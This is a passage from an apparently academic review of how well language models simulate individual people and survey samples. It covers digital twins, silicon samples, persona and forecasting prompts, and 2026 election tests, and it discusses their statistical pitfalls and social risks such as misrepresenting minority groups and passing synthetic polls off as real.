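| | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's error on Openness | about 1.1 | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

The median user in this group scored 4.25 out of 5 for Openness. A model that assumed everyone was very open would produce this pattern, doing well with the highest scorers and badly with the lowest.

The posts did help in some cases. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, they reduced its error on Agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But a random draw had an error of only 0.75, so the posts may have corrected a bad general assumption about people without giving the model much information about each user. GPT-4's predictions of Agreeableness were the most convincing case, because the posts improved them in more than one part of the range.

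The most accurate predictions vary less than people do, as with the digital twins, so larger errors at the extremes don't by themselves show that a model is using its information badly. If the evidence correlates with the scores at r, the best predictions for people z standard deviations above average will average r² × z standard deviations above it. With a correlation of 0.5, people two standard deviations above average should receive predictions averaging only half a standard deviation above it.

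The same caution applies to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), which tested several newer models on the *Twin-2K-500* data. On every task, the predictions tended to be too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high scores. But people's own earlier answers show this pattern too. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between answers that the same people gave about four weeks apart, so people who were two standard deviations above average the second time would have been only about 1.2 above it the first time. The pattern is a flaw in a model only if its predictions are closer to the average than the available evidence justifies.

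### Inferring a profile and expressing a given one

To complete the questionnaire from posts, a model must work out someone's personality and then answer accordingly. Di Cursi and colleagues tested the second step alone by replacing the posts in the prompt with the user's real trait scores. For Extraversion and Neuroticism, GPT-4 made smaller errors than the baselines for low, middle and high scorers. The three smaller models often gave answers too close to the middle for low or high scorers, even though the prompt stated the correct scores. Their poor results with the posts therefore can't be due only to difficulty in reading personality from text.

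Many persona studies, such as the value-anchor tests by Rozen and colleagues, examine only this second step. Success shows that a model can express a profile, but not that it could have inferred the profile from Person A's statements.

Inference also depends on whether the text contains relevant evidence. Giving the models more of a user's posts did not reliably reduce their errors, perhaps because most posts reveal little about personality. Zhang and Ma instead gave people's questionnaire answers to newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The answers most closely related to the Big Five worked almost as well as the whole record. Both produced predictions that were more accurate and less clustered around the average than those based on demographic facts alone.

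### Twins built from the German household panel

A person's recorded answers can be very informative if enough of them relate to the new questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They set aside 183 questions at random and used up to 728 others, plus 38 demographic facts, to describe each person. Three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor produced over two million answers across 60 combinations of model and method.

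The table shows results for Qwen 3 when it received the raw questions and answers and replied without reasoning first. Accuracy includes partial credit for near misses on ordered and numerical questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65–66% | 0 |
| 38 demographic facts | 70.6% | 0.265 |
| Facts and 182 answers | 70.6% | 0.248 |
| Facts and 364 answers | 73.2% | 0.351 |
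| Facts and 546 answers | 75.4% | 0.434 |
| Facts and 728 answers | 76.2% | 0.504 |

With reasoning turned on and all the answers provided, Gemma 4 reached 78.8% accuracy, the highest in the study, and Qwen 3 reached the highest correlation, 0.590. The Columbia twins' correlation averaged about 0.2. In *ValueSim*, older models given 232 answers at once mostly did little better than guessing, so these newer models seem much better at using a long record.

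Kinzinger and Hartmann also divided the questions into thirds by how well Qwen 3 answered them with no personal information. Going from demographic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third, where the model's default answer was usually wrong, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. The easiest questions also had less room for improvement, since the model was already about 90% accurate on them.

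However, the held-out answers come from the same 2023 survey as the rest of the record, so this is not a test over time. It also provides little evidence about values, because only 3.8% of the held-out questions, about seven, concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about migration, housing and work, where one fact about someone's life often implies another. The panel also includes many migrants and refugees, whose circumstances may be easy to tell apart from those of other residents. A correlation of 0.59 on such questions doesn't mean the twins would rank people equally well on tradition or benevolence.

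When the prompt contained the full record, all three models were more accurate with raw answers than with a written summary, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. The summaries tended to lose the strength of an answer, which is relevant to people with strong views. One woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. Her summary said only that she doesn't react that way, which would also fit a much milder answer.

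### Model error or a change in the person

When a persona gets wrong an answer that A gave in 2023, the model may have failed to use the information it had, or A may have answered carelessly or really changed. A retest shows how much of the error a better model could remove. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable over about four weeks, and 38.8% was noise. The language model accounted for only 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part. Inconsistent answers therefore explain less than half of the variation it missed.

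We can't apply this ceiling directly to the LISS panel, because the gap between answers is longer and people have had more time to change. But asking the same question in three different years can separate change from noise. Noise alone would lower the correlation between any two years equally, while real change lowers it more as the gap grows.

Suppose answers given one year apart correlate at 0.60 and answers given two years apart at 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by 0.60 gives 0.83, the correlation between people's underlying views in consecutive years. Dividing 0.60 by 0.83 gives 0.72, the correlation we would expect if people answered again before their views could change. So noise lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.72, and a year of real change lowers it further to 0.60. The calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable each year and that change in one year doesn't depend on change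 in the year before. The LISS core questions could provide the data.

A faithful simulation should also change when the person does, but there is little evidence that simulations do. Zhang and Ma simulated participants in a survey that followed the same people through the COVID-19 pandemic. For three of four models, changing the date in the prompt or adding information about events at the time altered accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The models usually identified the date they were given. Perhaps few people's answers depended on the date, so the small changes in accuracy don't prove that the models missed something important.

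Simulated people can also appear to change their opinions when nothing has happened. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people questioned ten days apart moved to the other side of a scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Several standard kinds of persona did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when a Qwen model answered twice. With a Gemma model, most kinds of persona switched less often than the real people. A researcher could therefore find a false shift in opinion with one model and miss a real shift with another.

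Adding people's experiences to their profiles may make changes in their simulated answers more realistic. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, used 15 waves of a British household survey to simulate 100 people. They gave each simulated person a record of life events and a small set of model weights, which they updated after every wave. They then measured the distance between simulated and real changes in answers from wave to wave, where 0 is a perfect match. Replacing a fixed profile with this method reduced the distance from 0.389 to 0.333 for Llama, from 0.361 to 0.340 for Ministral and from 0.347 to 0.306 for Qwen. Using randomly chosen events gave worse results than the full method in all three models, so the person's own history seems to matter.

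But this measure compares patterns of change across the group, so it could improve even if the predictions had the wrong people changing their minds. Testing individuals requires comparing each person's predicted change with their actual change. Lin and colleagues collected suitable data by surveying 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026. They report that people's confidence in the economy tended to persist, but that they revised their views around prominent public events. Views of the economy probably change faster than basic values, so a similar test for values would need to follow people for years.

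## Models in place of survey samples

Pollsters and market researchers usually want to know what share of the public supports a policy, or how far older and younger people disagree about it, rather than what a particular person thinks. Some now use a silicon sample, a set of respondents generated by a language model, to save the cost of interviewing people. *Synthetic respondents*, a researcher's notes on this practice, distinguishes estimating a group's opinion from predicting an individual's answers. A group estimate can be right even if the model is wrong about every member of the group.

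### From GPT-3 to the first objections

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, short descriptions of participants in a long-running survey of American voters and had it predict how each person voted. For elections from 2012 to 2020, the predicted and reported votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of the early studies.

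The method failed for independents, however. The descriptions included each person's party, and most people who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so always predicting a vote for that candidate would also have been right most of the time. That rule does not cover independents, so the model had to predict their votes from their other characteristics.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with Americans' answers in Pew Research Center polls. According to *AI-generated survey data*, every group of people was more representative of the public than any of the models, and training with human feedback made the models less representative. This matters for silicon samples because a persona that lacks relevant information may fall back on the model's default opinions.

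In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate how warmly different personas felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but 48% of the regression coefficients were wrong, and many of those had the wrong sign. These coefficients describe how ratings vary with people's characteristics, for example how much warmer the ratings become with each step to the left in politics. The results were also not reproducible.

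### What a correct average can hide

Suppose four Green voters and four Blue voters rate a policy from 1 to 5, and three imaginary simulations predict their ratings, in the same order:

| | Greens | Blues | Overall average | Gap between groups | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Swapped | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.22 |
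| Stereotyped | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Flattened | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three simulations get the overall average right, and each is off by an average of one point per person. The swapped simulation is wrong about all eight people, but its errors cancel within each group, so it would still suit a pollster who only wanted group averages. The stereotyped simulation doubles the gap between the parties and removes all disagreement within them. The flattened simulation removes the differences both between and within the parties.

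Exaggerated group differences and too little variation may sound contradictory, but the stereotyped simulation has both. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages

The variance within parties plus the variance between them is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 for the real people and 0 + 1 = 1 for the stereotyped simulation. The simulation's variance between parties is four times too large, but its total variance is too small because no simulated person disagrees with their own party.

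Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Let b be the error that all the simulated respondents share, and e the typical size of the errors that differ independently from one respondent to the next. With n respondents:

expected squared error of the average = b² + e²/n

If each simulated respondent's answer is typically off by 1 point and the errors are independent, the average of 1,000 respondents will typically be off by about 0.03 points. If the respondents also share an error of 0.3 points, the average will be off by about 0.3, and generating a hundred thousand more won't reduce the shared error. One model usually generates all the answers in a silicon sample, so shared errors are likely.

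### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published the most prominent test of silicon samples, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) created digital twins by putting people's profile information into models' prompts, then compared the twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

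The errors resembled those of the stereotyped simulation. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to agree almost unanimously on some questions.

If a group is divided but its twins are nearly unanimous, some of the twins must give wrong answers. Suppose 70% of the group's members support a policy, but 98% of their twins do. Even if every twin that opposes the policy matches a human who opposes it, 28% of the twins still disagree with their humans. A wrong distribution therefore sets a minimum number of individual errors, but a correct one sets no maximum, as the swapped simulation shows. This makes a silicon sample that fails to reproduce the group's distribution better evidence about individual profiles than one that succeeds.

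A twin that exaggerates party differences will be least accurate for people who disagree with most of their own party, and a personal profile matters most for unusual people like these.

Pew has an interest in the result because its reputation rests on interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*, states that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. The polling company Verasight has a similar interest because it sells access to human respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes four Verasight studies. In the last, Verasight tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The twins recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else and in results for particular groups.

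An academic study, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), reached a similar conclusion using ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including values. Three leading models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

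Depending on the topic, Ratto's models enlarged or shrank the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services and other everyday experiences, they removed real differences altogether. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking every group difference by a fixed amount. The right correction depends on the model and the topic, and finding it requires human answers.

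### Predicting the results of experiments

Silicon samples do better at predicting how people respond to a change. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with each experiment's messages and questions, and GPT-4 estimated how those respondents would answer under each condition. The researchers then compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

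The model's estimates of the messages' effects correlated strongly with the actual effects, so it could often predict which messages would work better. This is useful for choosing which vaccination messages to test on real people. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate forecasts than either did alone.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1/(effect size)², so a researcher who relied on a prediction double the real effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required. If the exaggeration is consistent, halving the predictions would remove most of this error without changing their ranking.

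The correlation in this study measures how well the model ranks treatments, not how well it ranks people. Suppose a message raises four people's support for a policy by 2, 0, 0 and 0 points, an average of 0.5. A model that predicts a rise of 0.5 for everyone gets the average right but misses that the message persuaded only one person. A model that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 2 also gets the average right but picks the wrong person.

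Most such experiments can't show whether a model has wrongly predicted a message's effect on a particular person. They show the message to some participants and not to others, then compare the two groups' averages, so nobody knows how any one participant would have answered in the other group. Researchers can still check the model's predictions of how the effect differs between subgroups, such as men and women. To check its predictions for individuals, they need to question the same people before and after the message, preferably with a comparison group that doesn't see it, to separate the message's effect from ordinary changes of mind.

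An average effect can also depend on things that have little to do with anyone's values. For example, most people find a clear message more persuasive than a confusing one, and a model can predict this from general knowledge about messages. The descriptions of hypothetical respondents in the prompt may then add very little to the prediction. Running the same experiments without the descriptions would show how much they add.

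GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's twins had especially large errors for Republicans. The two results are compatible, because a model can be wrong about how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how much a message would change that number. If it puts support at 20% before the message and 25% after, when the real figures are 40% and 45%, its estimates of support are 20 points too low, but it correctly predicts a 5-point increase.

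Results on familiar material may also overstate how well models simulate people on new material. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The rewording significantly reduced the similarity between the models' ratings and people's, by an amount that varied between models. The researchers recommend checking a model against human answers for each new experiment, which would limit the savings from simulation.

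In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) mentions new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted, with surprising accuracy, the results of randomised trials published in 2026. Such recent results are less likely than those of famous older experiments to be in a model's training data, so recall is a weaker explanation for the accuracy.

### Differences between groups in Europe

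The most favourable evidence on group opinion comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Imam (2026) trained an open model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result shows how one group, such as women or people of a certain age, answered one question. The model receives the national result and predicts how the group's result differs from it.

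Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same information, along with some examples. The baseline was a simple statistical model that takes the national result on the new question and adds each group's typical difference from the national result on earlier questions. The middle column below gives the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the group's published result, so lower is better. The last column gives the same measure for questions whose wording was absent from the trained model's data.

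| | Direction of group difference correct | Answers to move, opinion surveys | Answers to move, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imam's model | 84.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.9% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Statistical model | 76.8% | 6.8% | not compared |

The figures for direction cover 382 differences that were too large to be sampling noise. The gaps between Imam's model and the Claude models on this measure could easily be due to chance. The Claude models often predicted exactly the national figure for a group, which counted as half right. When they predicted a difference, they had the direction right 87% to 88% of the time, as did Imam's model. On new questions, the Claude models were clearly more accurate, even without training specific to this task.

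This seems to conflict with Ratto's finding that models do worse than giving every group the average. The most likely explanation is that Ratto's models had to estimate the average themselves, while Imam's were given it. A model may correctly predict that older people are more religious than younger people but misjudge how religious the country is overall. Model B in the earlier example of five people also got the order right but the level wrong.

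In another experiment by Imam, the trained model predicted what share of passengers would change their behaviour if part of a metro line closed. It predicted 11.8% when its input included a conventional estimate of 9.3%, and 45% when it didn't. Without the estimate, its answers also barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody can say which figure is closest, but a simulation that depends this much on the conventional estimate can't replace it.

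Even when given the national figure, the trained model improved on it only modestly. Across all the recent opinion surveys Imam tested, if each group were assigned the national result, 7.2% of answers would have to move to match the group's actual results. The trained model reduced this to 6.5%. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise in the published results, which no model could predict. The starting figure is already low, which makes the national average a strong baseline for groups. On most questions, the members of a demographic group answer much like everyone else. They disagree with one another far more than their group's average differs from the country's.

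Another baseline beat Imam's fine-tuned model on surveys taken after the base model's release. Most of these surveys repeated earlier questions, so Imam could take each group's last known gap from the national figure and assume it hadn't changed. With this baseline, 4.1% of predicted answers would have to move to match the survey results, compared with 4.6% for the fine-tuned model and 3.7% to 3.9% for the Claude models. The Claude models' lead over this baseline was small, and some of the published results may have been in their training data.

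Imam founded the company that is developing a commercial product from the trained model. Imam has not disclosed the data sources or training details, so other researchers can't reproduce the study exactly. The comparison favours the Claude models on new questions, and that result is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

We can't learn much about Person A from any of this. Knowing that women in a country are slightly more likely than men to support a policy barely helps a model predict whether a particular woman supports it. Imam also cites cross-national research on the European Social Survey in which the respondent's country acted as a fixed assumption that further details about the respondent did not change. A model that treats country this way will have trouble predicting the values of anyone who disagrees with most of their compatriots.

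### Playing a person or forecasting one

Most silicon samples ask a model to speak as a respondent. A researcher could instead ask what that kind of person would probably say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares these approaches using 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of country and language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered under four kinds of prompt:

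| Prompt | What the model learns or does |
|---|---|
| Language only | Answers in the local language, with no mention of a country |
| Personalisation | Learns which country the user comes from |
| Role play | Answers as someone from that country |
| Forecasting | Predicts, in the third person, how people there would answer |

Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those of the country's real population. For three of the four models, forecasting moved the answers in the right direction most reliably. Role play and personalisation had weaker or less stable effects. Answers improved mostly on religion, gender roles and material values related to work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

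One possible reason is that a forecast separates the model's own character from the prediction. When a model answers as a person from Egypt or Sweden, its training as a helpful assistant may still affect what it will say. With a third-person prompt, the model states a fact about other people, which is an ordinary task for an assistant. This explanation would fit Marks and colleagues' argument that the Assistant's preferences can influence other text the model writes, but the comparison of prompts doesn't test it.

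The scoring may also favour forecasting. The study's 21,008 answers work out at one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model. Suppose 60% of a country's people consider religion very important and 40% do not. A model asked to play someone from that country could reasonably answer as one of the 40%, but that single answer would look like a mistake. A model asked to forecast the country's answer would give the majority view every time. For a fairer test, researchers could collect many role-played answers and compare their distribution with a forecast that gives a probability for each option.

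The result is still a good reason not to assume that predicting Person A requires role play. The IndieValueCatalog test already uses a third-person prompt. But the personas here specified only a country, and fifty value statements might support role play much better than a nationality does. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same value statements in a role-play prompt and a third-person forecasting prompt, then score its answers to the same held-out questions. If the forecasts were more accurate there too, researchers who need to simulate A in conversation could have the model forecast A's position on a subject before writing the reply.

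### Surveys that reproduce themselves

Repeating a survey is a standard way to check it, but it can mislead when a model provides the answers. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues (2026), in *Re-fielding Replicability of Silicon Sample-based Marketing Research*, ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and surveyed three samples of people recruited online. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, a German research centre's account of the work, gives the average rate at which repeated surveys passed the researchers' checks for consistency:

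| How the respondents were produced | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Whole batch from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| One after another, each building on those before | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best synthetic surveys were therefore about as repeatable as surveys of people. But agreement between synthetic and human answers averaged below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability.

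The formula for the error of an average shows how this can happen. Rerunning a simulation reveals the part of the error that varies from run to run, e²/n, but not the shared error b, which is the same each time. The margin of error that pollsters usually report, which depends on the number of respondents, has the same limit. For a silicon sample, it measures how much the result would vary if the researcher ran the model again, but not how far the model's answers are from the public's.

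Consistency also varied with what was measured. Demographic facts and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, but perceptions of products, scores that combine several questions, and relationships between answers were much less so. Researchers usually measure values with combined scores, and a value profile consists largely of relationships between answers, so the 0.86 may overstate how repeatable a synthetic survey of values would be.

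### Measurement or forecast

Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts a countable future outcome, such as the number of votes for a candidate, while a measurement estimates something that already exists, such as the share of people who now hold an opinion. Recht considers opinions much harder to pin down than votes, because a survey can record the share of people who agree with a sentence without showing what they mean by agreeing.

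Forecasting doesn't require a researcher to interview anyone. Economic growth and a president's approval rating can help predict an election, and a language model is another source of predictions that we can judge by their accuracy. Verasight reports in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* that in 14 Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4. Recht, who is generally sceptical of silicon samples, calls language models excellent at prediction and says the academic disagreement is about measurement.

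Human polls also rely on statistical models, because pollsters can't obtain truly random samples and have to adjust for the people who don't respond. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) argues from Pew's experience that surveys measure attitudes well but predict turnout imperfectly, partly because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Recht also asks why we should trust the online panel when it disagrees with the silicon sample.

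One answer is that the panel can register a change despite its errors. If public opinion on immigration moves by ten points next month for reasons nobody expected, new interviews can detect the movement even if their estimate of the level is somewhat off. A silicon sample can detect it only if the model receives information that implies it. The same is true of Person A. A model may correctly forecast A's answer from fifty earlier statements, but if A's views have since changed, only A can supply the new answer.

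## Risks of replacing respondents, and what human data can correct

Companies are already paying to survey simulated people. In July 2026, a start-up called Simile raised $200 million, at a valuation of $2 billion, to sell simulations of real consumers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of these simulations in 2025 to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people. It claims 85% to 99% accuracy, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Daily Research News reports that Simile also sells a model that predicts how accurate each simulation will be. CVS's investment arm is one of Simile's backers, so CVS has a financial interest in Simile's success.

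Larger and older firms have followed. Qualtrics, which makes survey software, announced in March 2026 that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Another company, Aaru, was using AI agents instead of human respondents for election work by 2024.

Political parties can also test messages on synthetic focus groups. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli proposes rules for this. He says a party shouldn't use synthetic voters to learn how people make sense of politics, because a simulation lacks the silences and embarrassment that make a real focus group informative. A party may use them to help choose a message if the decision is minor and reversible, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. He also warns that models imitate outliers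 badly, and outliers often change other people's minds.

### Synthetic voters in the 2026 elections

The November 2026 US elections allowed a test on results that no model could have seen in training. Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It drew them from a detailed population table, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent party identification figures, and had a version of GPT-6 estimate how each would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

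| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that shared part | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared typical error is the squared average error plus the squared remainder (8.3² = 5.7² + 6.0²). Nearly half of the simulation's squared error therefore came from an error common to all the races, and without it the two methods were fairly close. Verasight sells human survey panels, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Fourteen races are also too few to show reliably how much better the polls were.

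The simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between demographic groups but understated their size, whereas Pew's twins tended to exaggerate such differences. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Party or past vote gives little guidance for these groups, so the model had to rely on its general assumptions.

Another simulation of the same elections erred in the other direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters life stories, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. Its simulation put the Democratic lead in the House elections at 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. A client with both simulations but no polls could not have known which way to adjust either one.

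### Groups that models flatten or speak for

If a company or government uses the simulation to decide what a group needs, errors about that group can do more harm than a wrong forecast. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect such errors. First, people rarely state their identity when they write online, so a document that mentions a blind person is often written by someone else, and a model told to speak as a blind person may repeat what sighted people imagine. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favours a group's most common view over its less common ones.

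To test this, they recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers compared both sets with answers from four 2023 models, using six measures of similarity. On what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4's answer about immigration in that role mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

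The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature made its text incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought the answers closer to those of group members, but differences remained.

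Wang and colleagues are most concerned that a model will present other people's views of a group as the group's own. Relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted less stigma and better accommodation. A simulation that repeats the carers' view would make that misunderstanding look like evidence from autistic people themselves.

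These results may not hold for newer models, and they depend on prompts that contain little more than a demographic label. A prompt with Person A's own statements avoids part of the problem, because A wrote or chose them. In the Stanford study, interviews and survey answers typically removed about half of the distortion that demographic prompts produced. The misportrayal also extended beyond disadvantaged groups. When the models answered as a White person, their answers resembled outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the consequences are worse for a small group that has few other ways to correct how it is portrayed.

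### False precision

A researcher can generate a million simulated respondents almost as easily as a thousand, and standard statistical tests treat each one as new evidence. Suppose people would answer two versions of a question the same way, but a model's average answers differ by 0.05 standard deviations. With 100 simulated people per version, the gap is about a third of its standard error, and a test would rarely detect it. With 10,000 per version, it is 3.5 standard errors, and the researcher would report a highly significant effect that doesn't exist in people.

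This seems to happen in practice. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison covering 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Some of those may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect, though it is unlikely that nearly all of them are.

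Simulating only as many people as a real study would recruit makes such false effects less likely to look significant, but it does not remove the error that the simulated people share.

### Many prompts to choose from

Researchers who simulate people must also choose a model, a temperature, which personal details to include, and whether to ask questions together or one at a time. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 252 combinations of such choices to simulate 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. The combinations varied widely in how well they ranked the people, matched the spread of their answers and reproduced the correlation between the questionnaires. A combination that did well on one of these measures often did badly on another.

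Cummins then tried 66 ways of rerunning part of the 2023 study that introduced silicon samples. The correlation between the patterns of association in the human and simulated data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could defend most of these setups and use them to reach opposite conclusions about whether simulation works.

The danger is greater when nobody has human answers to compare with. If each of 20 independent set-ups has a 5% chance of producing a false effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real set-ups share errors, so the actual figure will differ, but a researcher who tries many set-ups and reports only one can easily mislead readers unintentionally.

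Studies of people have the same weakness, since researchers can choose among many ways of analysing their data. But collecting new human data is expensive, which limits how often they can start again, while rerunning a simulation may take minutes. Researchers can guard against this weakness by registering the set-up in advance, reporting every set-up they tried, or using one set of human answers to choose a set-up and another to test it.

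### Opinions that change

A simulation built from old information may miss a change in public opinion. This may partly explain why Verasight's forecasts, which were matched to the 2024 result, were too Republican. But polls taken at the same time leaned the same way, so some voters may also have changed their minds in the last five weeks.

Adding recent news is at best a partial remedy. It can give a model information about events, but the poll was meant to measure how far people changed their minds. Jonaitis and colleagues found that simulated voters given news favoured the Democrats more than those without it, though the difference was very uncertain.

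An update to the model can also look like a change in opinion. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), notes that companies retrain and update models without notice. If a simulated approval rating falls by four points between March and June, the cause may be a shift in public opinion or an update to the model. Researchers can rule out an update by using one fixed version of the model, but its knowledge then goes out of date.

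### Simulated opinion in public debate

Readers can't discount a synthetic poll if they don't know it is synthetic. *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* (Tangermann) reports that the news site Axios published findings from Aaru about maternal health as if they came from American adults, and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. In August 2026, an organisation admitted inventing polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had already shared them, according to AAPOR (2026). Those polls were made up rather than simulated, but they show how easily figures without respondents can spread.

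Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that using models could also change public opinion. Politicians help decide which issues the public thinks about. If they take their idea of public opinion from a model and repeat it in speeches, voters may adjust their views to match the model's output. Karpas presents this as a concern, without evidence that it has happened. Stromer-Galley also accepts that human focus groups never captured opinion perfectly. However, even a bad focus group includes people who can say something the campaign didn't expect.

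In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who leads work on survey methods at Pew, expects that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but argues that the point of a poll is to ask people. On this view, a poll is partly a way for people to tell leaders about their difficulties, and an AI's guess doesn't give them that opportunity, even if it is correct.

### What accurate profiles would make possible

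Better models would reduce most of the risks above, but other risks grow as simulations of individuals improve. The first is loss of privacy. If a model can infer Person A's views on religion from statements about work and family, A can no longer keep those views private by leaving the religious questions blank. A's consent to share the harmless answers doesn't obviously cover the inference. A model that has learned from volunteers how such views go together could also infer the views of people who never volunteered.

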